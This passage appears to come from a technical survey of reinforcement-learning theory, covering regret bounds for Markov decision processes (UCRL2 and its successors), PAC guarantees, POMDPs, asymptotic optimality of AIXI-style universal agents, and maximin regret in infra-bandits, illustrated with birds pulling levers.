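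They also point out that Appel and Kosoy's benchmark is weaker than the minimax value, because it lets the opponent respond to the agent's actual action instead of only to the action probabilities. In the game with two cups, an opponent who can move the seed after seeing the bird's choice leaves the bird with nothing, so the benchmark is 0 instead of one half, and every policy meets it.

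## Diameter, mixing time and PAC guarantees in Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process has no opponent, and its transition probabilities stay fixed. Unlike in a bandit, however, an action changes which rewards the agent can reach later. A bird that pulls the wrong arm of a bandit misses at most one seed, but in a process with states it can keep missing seeds until it gets back to the state it was in.

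Suppose a bird lives in two rooms. In the good room, one lever gives a seed every time, and the other gives nothing and moves the bird to the bad room. The bad room has no seeds, and whatever the bird does there, it escapes to the good room with probability q per step. A bird that pulls the wrong lever therefore misses about 1/q seeds on average, or 100 if q is 0.01. At γ = 0.9999, a bird that starts in the bad room has a normalized loss of 0.01 if q is 0.01 and 0.5 if q is 0.0001. If q is 0, the room is a trap and the loss is 1 at every γ.

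### Diameter, span and mixing time

A process is *communicating* if some policy can eventually reach any state from any other. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that this depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The two rooms therefore communicate for every q above 0.

The *diameter* D measures how well they communicate. For each pair of states, some policy gets from one to the other fastest on average, and D is the largest of these average times. Here D is 1/q, the average time needed to leave the bad room, and it becomes infinite at q = 0.

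The *bias span* H is the largest difference in total long-run reward between two starting states under an optimal policy. In the two rooms it is also 1/q, but if the bad room paid 0.9 per step it would be only 0.1/q. With rewards in [0, 1], H never exceeds D, because a bird in the poorer state can travel to the richer one, missing at most D seeds on average along the way, and then do equally well.

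*Mixing time* is a property of a policy. Once we fix a policy, the states form a Markov chain, and the mixing time is the number of steps until the distribution over states barely depends on the starting state. With q = 0.01, a bird that always pulls the seed lever needs 138 steps before its distribution over rooms is within 0.25 of the long-run one, because it may start in the bad room. A bird that always pulls the wrong lever is within 0.01 after a single step. Both birds are in the same process, whose diameter is 100. If the bird could switch rooms at will, the diameter would be 1, but a bird that never switched would stay in its starting room forever, so its mixing time would be infinite.

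*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) uses a variant called the ε-return mixing time, the number of steps after which a policy's average reward stays within ε of its long-run value from any starting state. For the bird that always pulls the seed lever, this is about D/ε, or 1,000 steps when ε = 0.1.

### UCRL2

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced the diameter D and UCRL2, an algorithm that extends UCB to communicating processes. The benchmark is ρ\*, the best long-run average reward per step, and regret after T steps is Tρ\* minus the reward collected. UCRL2 runs in episodes and takes the numbers of states S and actions A as input, but not D.

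1. At the start of an episode, the agent estimates the mean reward and the transition probabilities of every state–action pair. After n visits to a pair, the confidence set contains every transition distribution whose total absolute difference from the estimate is at most √(14S ln(2At/δ)/n), where t is the current step. Rewards get a similar margin.
2. Among all processes within these margins, the agent finds the one that allows the highest average reward, and computes a nearly optimal policy for it. Jaksch and colleagues do this by treating the choice of transition probabilities as an extra action. At each stage of the calculation, the planner shifts as much probability as the margins allow towards the most valuable next state.
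3. The agent follows this policy until its visits to some pair during the episode equal its visits to that pair before the episode. Then it plans again.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret at every T > 1 is at most

34·DS√(AT ln(T/δ)).

The proof has the same structure as the one for UCB.

1. If the true process lies in the confidence set, the planned average reward is at least ρ\*, apart from a small planning error. Regret is therefore at most the amount by which the plan overestimates what the agent collects.
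2. An error in the transition probabilities matters only as far as next states differ in value. In the optimistic process these values also differ by at most D, since the agent could always travel as it would in the true process. The nth visit to a pair therefore contributes about D√(S/n), ignoring logarithms.
3. Summing 1/√n over N visits gives at most 2√N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum over all SA pairs is of order √(SAT), so the total is of order D√S·√(SAT) = DS√(AT).
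4. Random transitions add a martingale term of order D√T, by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality.
5. Each change of plan can cost up to D. The doubling rule keeps the number of episodes below about SA log₂(8T/(SA)). With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 1,500 plans in 10¹² steps. An agent that replanned at every step could not use this argument.

The constants are large. For S = 10, A = 4, D = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 34,000·√(4T ln(20T)), which falls below T, the largest possible regret, only after about 1.3 × 10¹¹ steps. Guaranteeing a regret of 0.1 per step takes about 1.5 × 10¹³ steps. Wide confidence sets are part of the reason. The L1 distance between two distributions is at most 2, so at step 100,000 the confidence set for a state-action pair with fewer than about 580 visits rules out no transition distribution.

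Jaksch and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) on some process with diameter D. The theorem requires at least 10 states and 10 actions, so it does not cover the example above, which has only 4 actions. With 10 actions and T = 10¹², the lower bound is 1.5 million and the upper bound is 6 × 10¹¹, which is 400,000 times larger. The constants account for a factor of about 2,300, the dependence on D and S for a factor of 32, and the logarithm for the rest.

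A variant of the two rooms suggests why D belongs under the square root. Suppose the agent is returned from the good room to the bad room with probability q per step, and one of A levers in the bad room opens the door with probability q + ε instead of q. The right lever raises the average reward by about ε/(4q), but one pull gives a KL divergence of about ε²/(2q). The agent can't reliably find the lever in T steps if ε is about √(qA/T). Since D is about 1/q, its regret is then of order √(AT/q) = √(DAT). Hiding the lever among S rooms multiplies the number of candidates by S.

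### Closing the gap between the bounds

Later work removed the extra factor of √(DS) in stages. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) used margins that shrink when the observed variance is small. Its bound is of order √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of possible next states for any action. *REGAL* (2012) replaced D with the bias span H, so its bound also covers *weakly communicating* processes. These may contain extra states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy, which make D infinite but leave H finite.

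Designers often include unreachable states by accident. In a standard taxi simulation, 100 of the 500 combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination can never arise from any starting configuration. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, found that UCRL2's regret grew linearly in this simulation. An optimistic agent assumes that a state it has never seen gives the maximum reward, so it keeps trying to reach it. Their algorithm TUCRL ignores a transition to an unseen state once the agent has tried the action often enough without reaching that state, but occasionally reconsiders it.

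*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) compares how long each algorithm takes to reach the optimal √(HSAT) rate. The last column gives the values of the paper's formulas for H = 100, S = 10 and A = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Order of regret | Must know H? | Steps until the bound has the optimal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
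| UCRL2 (2010) | DS√(AT) | No | Never |
| SCAL (2018) | HS√(AT) | Yes | Never |
| EBF (2019), not practical to compute | √(HSAT) | Yes | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| PMEVI-DT (2024) | √(HSAT) | No | 10⁷² |
| FOCUS (2026) | √(HSAT) | No | 4 × 10⁷ |
| FOCUS (2026), given H | √(HSAT) | Yes | 4 × 10⁵ |

Given H, the FOCUS algorithm of Zamir and colleagues has regret of order HSA in a process without random transitions, almost independent of T. They also prove that knowing H is an advantage, since without it no algorithm can reduce the additional terms in the bound below order H²SA. By contrast, *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) shows that an agent can achieve the optimal rate without knowing H if it can sample any transition from a simulator. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that in robust Markov decision processes, which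 let the transitions vary within a set, the ordinary span and its worst-case counterpart can take unrelated values.

The analysis of FOCUS starts from a weaker quantity called γ-regret, which compares the agent's reward at each step with the best normalized discounted value *from the agent's current state*. Like the benchmark in Hutter's theorem about a single policy for all times, this one doesn't count reward that became unreachable when the agent entered a trap, so sublinear bounds exist even for processes that contain traps. In a weakly communicating process, ordinary regret exceeds γ-regret by at most (1 − γ)T times the span of the discounted values. With γ = 1 − 1/T, this difference is at most 2H.

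For a fixed process, regret can grow logarithmically, as in bandits. UCRL2 has expected regret of order D²S²A ln T/g, where g is the gap in average reward between the best and next-best policies. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that the best possible coefficient of ln T is finite for every communicating process with binary rewards, and at most 16SAD³/g².

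### Counting mistakes

Before UCRL2, most finite-time guarantees for reinforcement learning were of the PAC type. Kearns and Singh's algorithm E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit) treats a state as known once the agent has tried its actions often enough to estimate their effects. If the agent can perform nearly optimally while staying in known states, it does so. Otherwise, good policies must leave the known states fairly often, so the agent can plan a short route to an unknown one. Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-max handles both cases together by planning as if every unknown state gave the maximum reward.

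With probability at least 1 − δ, E3 takes a number of steps polynomial in M, S, 1/ε and 1/δ to reach an average reward within ε of that of the best policy whose ε-return mixing time is at most M. Restricting the mixing time is reasonable because no agent can match a policy's long-run average reward in less time than the policy takes to approach it. But E3 and R-max need M as an input. An agent can try M = 1, 2, 3, …, but Jaksch and colleagues point out that it has no criterion for when to stop, and that the bound then becomes exponential in the true mixing time.

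For discounted reward, an algorithm is usually called PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which its policy is more than ε worse than the best policy from the current state is at most polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) proves upper and lower bounds on this number that match up to logarithmic factors, though the upper bound assumes that each action has at most two possible next states. Like γ-regret, this definition compares an algorithm that has entered a trap only with the best policy available from there.

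In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) show that PAC guarantees and regret guarantees do not imply each other. They consider processes that restart in episodes, of which a bandit is the simplest case.

A PAC bound for a fixed ε allows the agent to be ε/2 worse than optimal forever, so its regret may be linear. If the designer chooses ε based on the horizon T, and the agent makes at most 1/ε² mistakes, each adding at most 1 to the regret, then the regret is at most 1/ε² + εT. With the best choice of ε, this bound grows as T^{2/3}. For a million episodes, ε = 0.01 gives a bound of 20,000, while √T is 1,000.

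Conversely, an agent that knows the best lever but pulls the worst one on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has regret of at most √T, yet it never stops making mistakes. UCB also retries every lever forever, because its bonus contains ln T.

Dann and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε, no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite PAC bound on all two-lever bandits. Suppose the levers pay with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and the PAC bound ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent pulls lever 2 at most F times. If lever 2 instead pays with probability 0.7, any record with at most F pulls of it is at least 0.6^F times as likely as before. The agent therefore pulls the better lever at most F times with probability at least (1 − δ)·0.6^F, so its expected regret grows linearly. That growth may be very slow, though, since with F = 100 this argument guarantees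 a loss of only about 10⁻²³ per step. The conflict therefore matters more in the limit than over any practical lifetime.

*Uniform-PAC* requires the bound on mistakes to hold for every ε at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent's errors must then tend to zero. If, for every ε, at most C/ε² episodes have an error above ε, then the kth largest error is at most √(C/k), and the regret over T episodes, which is the sum of the errors, is at most 2√(CT). Dann and colleagues achieve such a guarantee with confidence margins that shrink like √(ln ln n/n) and don't grow with T. Uniform-PAC still permits linear *expected* regret, because the bound can fail with probability up to δ, and the errors are then unconstrained.

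Some authors use "PAC" for a third standard, which judges only the policy the learner outputs at the end. A regret bound does imply this one, as RL Theory's *Introduction* notes. If the learner outputs one of its T past policies at random, the expected error is the regret divided by T.

### Hidden states without resets

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only observations that depend on a hidden state. It can't tell whether it has returned to an earlier state, so it can't easily compare two policies from the same starting point. A reset would solve this problem, and Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour show in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* that an agent can approximate one whenever every hidden state is reachable from every other.

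The homing strategy is to act at random for a while. The agent only needs the distribution over hidden states to become nearly the same wherever it began, so it need not reach any particular state. If one run of K random actions brings any two starting distributions to within 1/2 of each other, ten runs bring them to within 1/1,024. But if every action moves a bird from one of two rooms to the other, its room after a fixed number of steps always depends on where it started. The strategy therefore includes imaginary "stay" actions, which the agent skips. These make the number of real steps random, so the bird's final room depends less on its starting room.

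The simplest algorithm works in phases. In phase t, the agent tries every policy that lasts t steps, homing after each trial. It then repeats the best one, still homing after each run, for long enough that the time spent on trials becomes negligible. Homing uses a share of order K ln t/t of the agent's time, which tends to zero, so the average reward tends to the optimum. This is extremely slow, since even with two actions and two observations there are 2³¹, or about two billion, deterministic policies lasting five steps. Instead of trying every policy, a second algorithm estimates the probabilities of observations after each short history. The time it needs is exponential in the number of steps that an optimal policy takes to approach its average reward, and polynomial in K. The number of hidden states does not appear directly in the bound, although it may affect K.

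For finitely many such POMDPs, the agent can use the largest of their homing times. The theorem about finite subsets then implies that every countable class of finite communicating POMDPs is learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states this result without a rate. Rates require further assumptions. For example, Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar prove that posterior sampling has regret of order ln T when the agent knows how observations depend on states and there are finitely many possible transition models.

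### Bounded and unbounded diameters

A class of processes is uniformly learnable if they all have the same S states and A actions and a diameter of at most D. The best normalized discounted reward exceeds ρ\* by at most (1 − γ)D, so the conversion from steps to discounts works as it did for bandits. UCRL2 with δ = 1 − γ then has normalized regret of order DS√(A(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))), plus at most (1 − γ)D.

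Without a common bound on the diameter, uniform learnability can fail even if every process in the class is communicating. Suppose the bird starts in a poor room where it can collect 0.5 per step or push at a door. Pushing earns nothing and opens the door with probability q. Once through the door, the bird can collect 1 per step or return. The class contains one process for each q with 0 < q ≤ 1.

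The class is learnable pointwise by the same rule as for the lever that gives a reward only after k unrewarded pulls. The bird pushes up to 1/√(1 − γ) times, then settles for 0.5 if the door is still shut. But at γ = 0.9999 this allows only 100 pushes. If q is 0.001, the door stays shut with probability 0.9, and the regret is about 0.37.

No other policy fixes this. Let f be the share of its discounted lifetime that the bird would spend pushing at a door that never opens.

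- If f is at least 1/12, the regret is at least about 1/24 when q is extremely small, since each push gives up 0.5.
- If f is less than 1/12, let q = 2(1 − γ). A bird that always pushes until the door opens earns about 2/3. The learning bird's chance of opening the door adds at most 2f to its reward, so it earns at most 0.5(1 − f) + 2f, which is less than 0.625. Its regret is again at least about 1/24.

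At every γ near one, some process in the class therefore has regret of about 0.04 or more.

Fruit and colleagues use a similar family, including q = 0, to show that no algorithm can meet two reasonable demands, even if it knows T. The first is that for every q above 0, regret per step should become small after a number of steps polynomial in 1/q. The second is that regret should grow only like a power of ln T when q is 0. An agent that pushes only ln T times in T steps would usually need about e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, steps to find a door with q = 0.01. Fruit and colleagues recommend giving up the logarithmic rate. A known bound on the span removes the conflict, because the agent can stop pushing once it has ruled out every door that the bound allows. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) similarly finds that, for bandits whose arms have hidden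 states, a rate of ln T is possible if the agent has a bound on the span, but regret must grow faster than ln T otherwise.

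## Asymptotic optimality of universal agents

The processes in the previous section had a known number of states, and the best guarantees also needed a bound on the diameter or span. This section considers the other extreme, the class of every environment that a computer program can simulate. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent for a prior over this class. The prior usually gives an environment a weight of 2^{−K}, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment with a 100-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 110 bits. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, so AIXI is only a theoretical ideal.

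By construction, no agent earns more than AIXI on average under this prior. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI need not earn the most in each environment. The class of computable environments includes the heaven-and-hell pair, so it isn't learnable, and the theorem that Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable class doesn't apply. Any guarantee for all computable environments therefore needs a weaker standard.

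### Optimal from here on

The usual standard keeps the discount factor γ fixed and lets the agent's age grow. At each step, the gap is the highest normalized discounted reward that any policy could still earn from the current history, minus what the agent's own policy would earn. An agent in hell has a gap of zero because no policy could do better from there.

- An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment in the class, the gap tends to zero with probability one.
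- It is *asymptotically optimal in mean* if the expected gap tends to zero.
- It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, with probability one, the average of the gaps so far tends to zero.

Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0. An agent that pulls the bad lever only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 mistakes in the first million steps, so it is weakly optimal. But its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimal value at each mistake, so it is not optimal in mean.

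Suppose that at each step t the bird decides, with probability 1/t, to pull the bad lever twice in a row. It will be halfway through such a pair infinitely often, with a gap of at least 1 − γ each time, so it is not strongly optimal. But the probability of being halfway through a pair tends to zero, so it is optimal in mean. If the bird made a new random choice before every pull, it would also be strongly optimal, because its chance of pulling the bad lever soon would always be small.

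### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal. According to Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. No Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly optimal in all computable environments, because it eventually stops exploring.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example with γ = 0.9. Lever 1 always pays 0.5. Lever 2 pays nothing before step i and 1 from then on. The prior gives probability 1/2 to lever 2 never paying, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i from 0 upwards. At the start it is worth trying lever 2 once, which raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But suppose the agent pulls lever 2 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the lever never pays is now 102/103, and another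 pull would cost the agent one step's reward. The expected value of trying again is at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

so the agent never does. If lever 2 starts to pay at step 200, the gap is 0.5 forever.

This class has no traps, and every hypothesis has positive weight. It is also learnable in the earlier sense, because a more patient agent would test lever 2 later in life. The agent fails because its patience is fixed, while a new test becomes less and less likely to succeed.

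### The role of the discount function

Lattimore and Hutter ask whether any other agent can do better, using the class of all deterministic computable environments. They first show that, for every computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal. Suppose "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays nothing. With γ = 0.99, the next 29 steps carry just over a quarter of the total discount weight. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop playing "down" 29 times in a row, since its value at the start of each such run would be about 0.125 below optimal. A second environment could be identical except that, after the agent's last such run, another run of 29 would make every later "down" pay 1. The agent never discovers this difference, so it earns at most 0.5, while always playing "down" would earn about 0.75.

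Whether weak optimality is possible depends on the discount function. With geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent that lists all the environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step t, with probability 1/t, the agent also starts a burst of about ln t random actions. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, but take up a vanishing share of the agent's time.

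If step k instead has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), no policy is weakly optimal. The agent's horizon then grows in proportion to its age, and so does the time a thorough search takes, so repeated searches would use up a fixed share of its life. Hutter's theorem about a single policy for all times has the same growing horizon, but it covers only classes of environments in which the agent can always recover.

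These guarantees don't limit how long the agent takes to become near-optimal. The agent with random bursts explores for only about 95 of its first million steps. Producing 29 "downs" in a row by chance takes about a billion random actions on average, and the bursts contain that many only after roughly 10^20,000 steps. The agent is also incomputable. No computable deterministic policy can be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, because for any such policy, some computable environment simulates it and rewards only the actions it doesn't choose.

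Agents that randomize can achieve strong asymptotic optimality. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) prove that their agent Inq does so in every computable environment, including random ones, if its horizon stays bounded. A random policy can explore at step t with probability 1/t, for example, which tends to zero but still leads to infinitely many trials. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more, and it decides at every step whether to continue an exploratory plan. With suitable priors there is only a finite amount to learn, so its exploration probability tends to zero.

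### Dogmatic priors

AIXI's failure could be much worse than missing an occasional opportunity. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a prior can make it follow almost any fixed plan. Let π be any computable policy, let ξ be the weighted average of all the environments under some ordinary universal prior, and let ε be a small positive number. *There is another prior, with positive weight on every environment, under which the Bayes-optimal agent follows π for as long as ξ predicts that π will earn more than ε.*

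1. Let ν be the environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. This environment belongs to AIXI's class.
2. Give ν a weight of 1/(1 + ε), and share the remaining ε/(1 + ε) among all environments in their old proportions. With ε = 0.1, these weights are 0.91 and 0.09.
3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability. No evidence ever favours one over the other, so their weights never change.
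4. A deviation leads to hell with probability 1/(1 + ε), so it earns at most ε/(1 + ε) on average. This is less than ε, while following π earns more than ε.

Suppose the policy π is to keep stepping on a lever that gives a reward of 0.3. With ε = 0.1, the bird expects about 0.3 if it follows π and at most 0.09 if it does anything else, so it never discovers that another lever gives a reward of 1. Leike and Hutter also describe a bit-prediction task where such a prior makes AIXI predict only a third of the bits correctly, fewer than random guessing would.

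In prediction, changing the programming language that defines Kolmogorov complexity adds only a bounded number of errors. Leike and Hutter's result shows that no similar guarantee holds for agents. It is also hard to exclude dogmatic priors by requiring that the new language can run the old one's programs with little overhead, because the overhead is only about log₂(1/ε) bits, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01.

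A countable class with positive weights doesn't solve the problem. The inequality r_h ≤ B/w_h still holds, but it guarantees learning only if the Bayesian regret B tends to zero, which no agent can achieve in a class with these traps. Two hypotheses are enough to show this. Suppose lever 1 gives reward 0.3 under both. Lever 2 always gives reward 1 under the first hypothesis, which has prior weight 0.29, and leads to hell under the second, which has weight 0.71. Lever 2 then has expected value 0.29, so the Bayes-optimal agent never tries it, whatever γ is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic construction to classes that don't contain the average ξ by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes deviation.

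Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, observe that Bayesian agents can fail to be asymptotically optimal even on finite classes of environments, and prove that optimistic agents are asymptotically optimal on any finite or compact class. In the two-lever example, an optimist tries lever 2 and still counts as asymptotically optimal even if that leads to hell. With a 71% chance of hell, the Bayesian agent's refusal to explore looks like the better decision.

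### Posterior sampling and recoverability

Posterior sampling also explores enough to overcome a dogmatic prior. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that posterior sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. The agent samples an environment, follows the best policy for it until most of the discount weight has passed, and then samples again.

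The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian agent's predictions about its own experience become accurate. The agent has a lasting chance of following the best policy for any environment that stays plausible, including the true one. A sampled environment that is still plausible late in the agent's life must therefore give nearly the correct rewards for both its own best policy and the true environment's best policy. Its own best policy gets at least as much reward as the other in the sampled environment, so it must get nearly as much in the true one.

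The agent isn't strongly optimal, because it follows each sampled policy for a while even if the policy is bad. Both papers by Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as weakly optimal and cite Leike and colleagues, who left open whether it is.

For asymptotic optimality to imply small regret, the agent must be able to recover from early mistakes. An environment is *recoverable* if the expected value of acting optimally from step t onwards depends less and less, as t grows, on which policy the agent followed before. Leike and colleagues prove that in a recoverable environment, any agent that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret against the best policy for each number of steps. The theorem also requires that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, and it gives no rate for the regret.

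With geometric discounting, recoverability is a very strong condition. The bird in the earlier example has a good room and a bad room, and leaves the bad room with probability 0.01 per step. At γ = 0.99, being in the bad room reduces the bird's value by about 0.5 at every time step, so the environment isn't recoverable. Leike and colleagues suggest weights of e^{−√t}/√t, for which the horizon grows roughly like √t. With these weights, being in the bad room reduces the value by only about 0.05 at step one million, and by less and less after that. Under such discounting, every weakly communicating process with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent can't see the state.

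### Exploring until destruction

In environments that aren't recoverable, asymptotic optimality may be a harmful goal. Cohen and colleagues prove this under a "No Heaven" assumption, which says that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach the maximum of 1. *For any event, a strongly optimal agent eventually either causes it or loses the ability to cause it, with probability one.*

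1. Suppose a recognizable situation keeps recurring, and the agent carries out some computable plan in it only finitely often.
2. Some computable environment matches the true one so far, but would give the maximum reward forever if the agent completed the plan once more.
3. The agent never does so, and therefore has the same experience in both environments. In the second, a reward of 1 forever is within reach but the agent's value stays below 1, so its gap doesn't tend to zero. This contradicts strong optimality, so the agent must try every such plan infinitely often.
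4. If a plan causes the event with probability at least ε each time, the chance that it hasn't happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which tends to zero. With ε = 0.001, it is about 1% after 4,600 attempts.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it can't destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents. For example, an asymptotically optimal agent would have to test whether jumping from high enough makes it possible to fly, and keep testing it.

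Step 2 requires the agent to treat every computable environment as a real possibility. An agent that knows it faces an ordinary bandit has no reason to test elaborate plans. The theorem also sets no time limit, so 10^20,000 steps would satisfy it. It therefore works better as an argument against the standard than as a forecast about any particular agent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that it may be reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, and they propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. But an agent that relies on its prior for caution needs a good prior, and the dogmatic construction shows that positive weights don't guarantee one.

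### Beliefs that leave something open

The guarantees so far assume realizability, but for pure prediction, a universal prior can sometimes succeed without it. Suppose each even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and no program generates them. The even bits are still easy to learn to predict.

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) shows that a universal predictor can learn a pattern that covers only some of the bits in a sequence. Suppose a computable rule either predicts the next bit or abstains, and its predictions are always correct. Then, at the steps where the rule predicts, the universal predictor's probability for the correct bit tends to one, whatever the other bits are. The rule resembles a law that fixes some observations and leaves the rest open. The theorem gives no convergence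 rate and doesn't cover patterns that are themselves random.

Some programs stop producing output, so the predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than one. The theorem holds if the predictor rescales them to add up to one. Without rescaling, the probability of the correct bit may not converge to one, even in the repeated-bit example.

AIXI's environments can also have missing probability, which is commonly interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the standard method, which assigns the missing probability to an extra symbol. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose treating it as ignorance instead. The incomplete hypothesis then becomes a credal set of every distribution that fills in the missing probability, and the agent assumes the worst of them.

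The two interpretations agree if the lowest possible reward is zero, because the worst continuation is then as bad as death. Otherwise they can rank policies differently. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, rescaled to rewards in [0, 1], a safe action gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives a reward of 1, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the hypothesis stops making predictions, starting with that step's reward. With γ = 0.5, always taking the safe action has value 0.5. Always taking the risky one has value 1/3 if missing probability means death, and 2/3 if it means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 0.5.

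Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, and they cite Appel and Kosoy's work as a related use of imprecise probability. They don't prove a regret bound or any form of asymptotic optimality for the resulting agent. They acknowledge that treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

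## Regret when each hypothesis allows a set of distributions

Regret bounds exist for infra-bandits, in which each arm has a credal set. An arm's guarantee is its lowest expected reward over that set, and v is the highest guarantee of any arm. The maximin regret over T steps is Tv minus the lowest expected total reward that Murphy can impose.

Suppose lever 1 gives a seed with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The lowest possible probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, so lever 2 is the maximin arm and v is 0.4, even if the actual probabilities are always 0.7 for lever 1 and 0.4 for lever 2. In that case, a bird that uses lever 2 for all 10,000 steps collects about 4,000 seeds, about 3,000 fewer than lever 1 would have given, yet its maximin regret is zero. A bird that always uses lever 1 collects about 7,000 seeds but has a maximin regret of 1,000,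 because Murphy could have kept lever 1 at 0.3.

If the bird doesn't know the intervals, Murphy can exploit the way it learns. Suppose the bird tries each lever 100 times and then commits to the better one. Murphy sets lever 1 to 0.7 and lever 2 to 0.4 during the trial, then drops lever 1 to 0.3 once the bird commits to it. Over 10,000 steps the bird collects about 3,050 seeds, 950 below the benchmark, and this shortfall grows in proportion to T. For ordinary bandits, the same method has regret of order T^{2/3} with a suitable trial length.

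The bird can protect itself by continuing to update its averages. After 300 more pulls, lever 1's average falls to 0.4, and the bird starts to switch. By then lever 1 has given about 160 seeds in 400 pulls, the same as lever 2 guarantees, because the extra seeds Murphy gave early on as bait offset the later losses.

### Checking the learnability proof

The proof sketch in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* relies on this effect. According to the sketch, an agent that follows the best record so far, with occasional exploration, will bring its average loss down to the guaranteed level or better. The claim is correct but needs an argument, because Murphy's outcomes are neither independent nor identically distributed.

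The argument is simplest if the agent knows T and explores at the start. It pulls each of K arms m times, and from then on pulls the arm whose average reward over *all* its pulls so far is highest.

1. Let arm 1 be the arm with guarantee v. Given the past, each pull of arm 1 has an expected reward of at least v, so the running sum of v minus the reward is a supermartingale. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the average after any given number n ≥ m of pulls is below v − ε with probability at most e^{−2mε²}. With ε = √(ln T/m) this is 1/T², and adding over all n gives at most 1/T.
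2. If this failure doesn't happen, any arm that the agent picks after the trial has an average of at least v − ε at that moment, since it beats arm 1's average.
3. Consider the last time the agent picks arm i. Before that pull, arm i gave at least v − ε per pull, and the pull itself loses at most 1. An arm that the agent never picks after the trial loses at most m. The total shortfall from Tv is therefore at most εT + (K − 1)m.
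4. A failure costs at most T and has probability at most 1/T, which adds at most 1.

The maximin regret is thus at most T√(ln T/m) + (K − 1)m + 1. Choosing m to minimize this bound gives about 1.9((K − 1)T² ln T)^{1/3}, which is of order T^{2/3} up to the logarithmic factor. For two levers and 10,000 steps, m is about 613 and the bound is about 1,840.

The proof makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many arms, and the agent sees rewards between 0 and 1.
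- The guarantee holds at every pull, given everything that happened before. A promise about the long-run average would not be enough.
- Murphy chooses the distribution but not the outcome drawn from it.
- The credal sets never change, so no action can spoil a later one.
- The averages include every pull. If the bird judged levers only by scheduled test pulls, Murphy could set lever 1 to 0.7 on the tests and 0.3 at all other times.

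The original sketch spreads exploration over the agent's whole lifetime, so it does not need to know the horizon in advance. Restarting the version above, doubling the horizon each time, also gives a bound at every T. The earlier conversion then gives a normalized discounted regret of order (1 − γ)^{1/3}, up to logarithmic factors.

### A better rate from adversarial bandits

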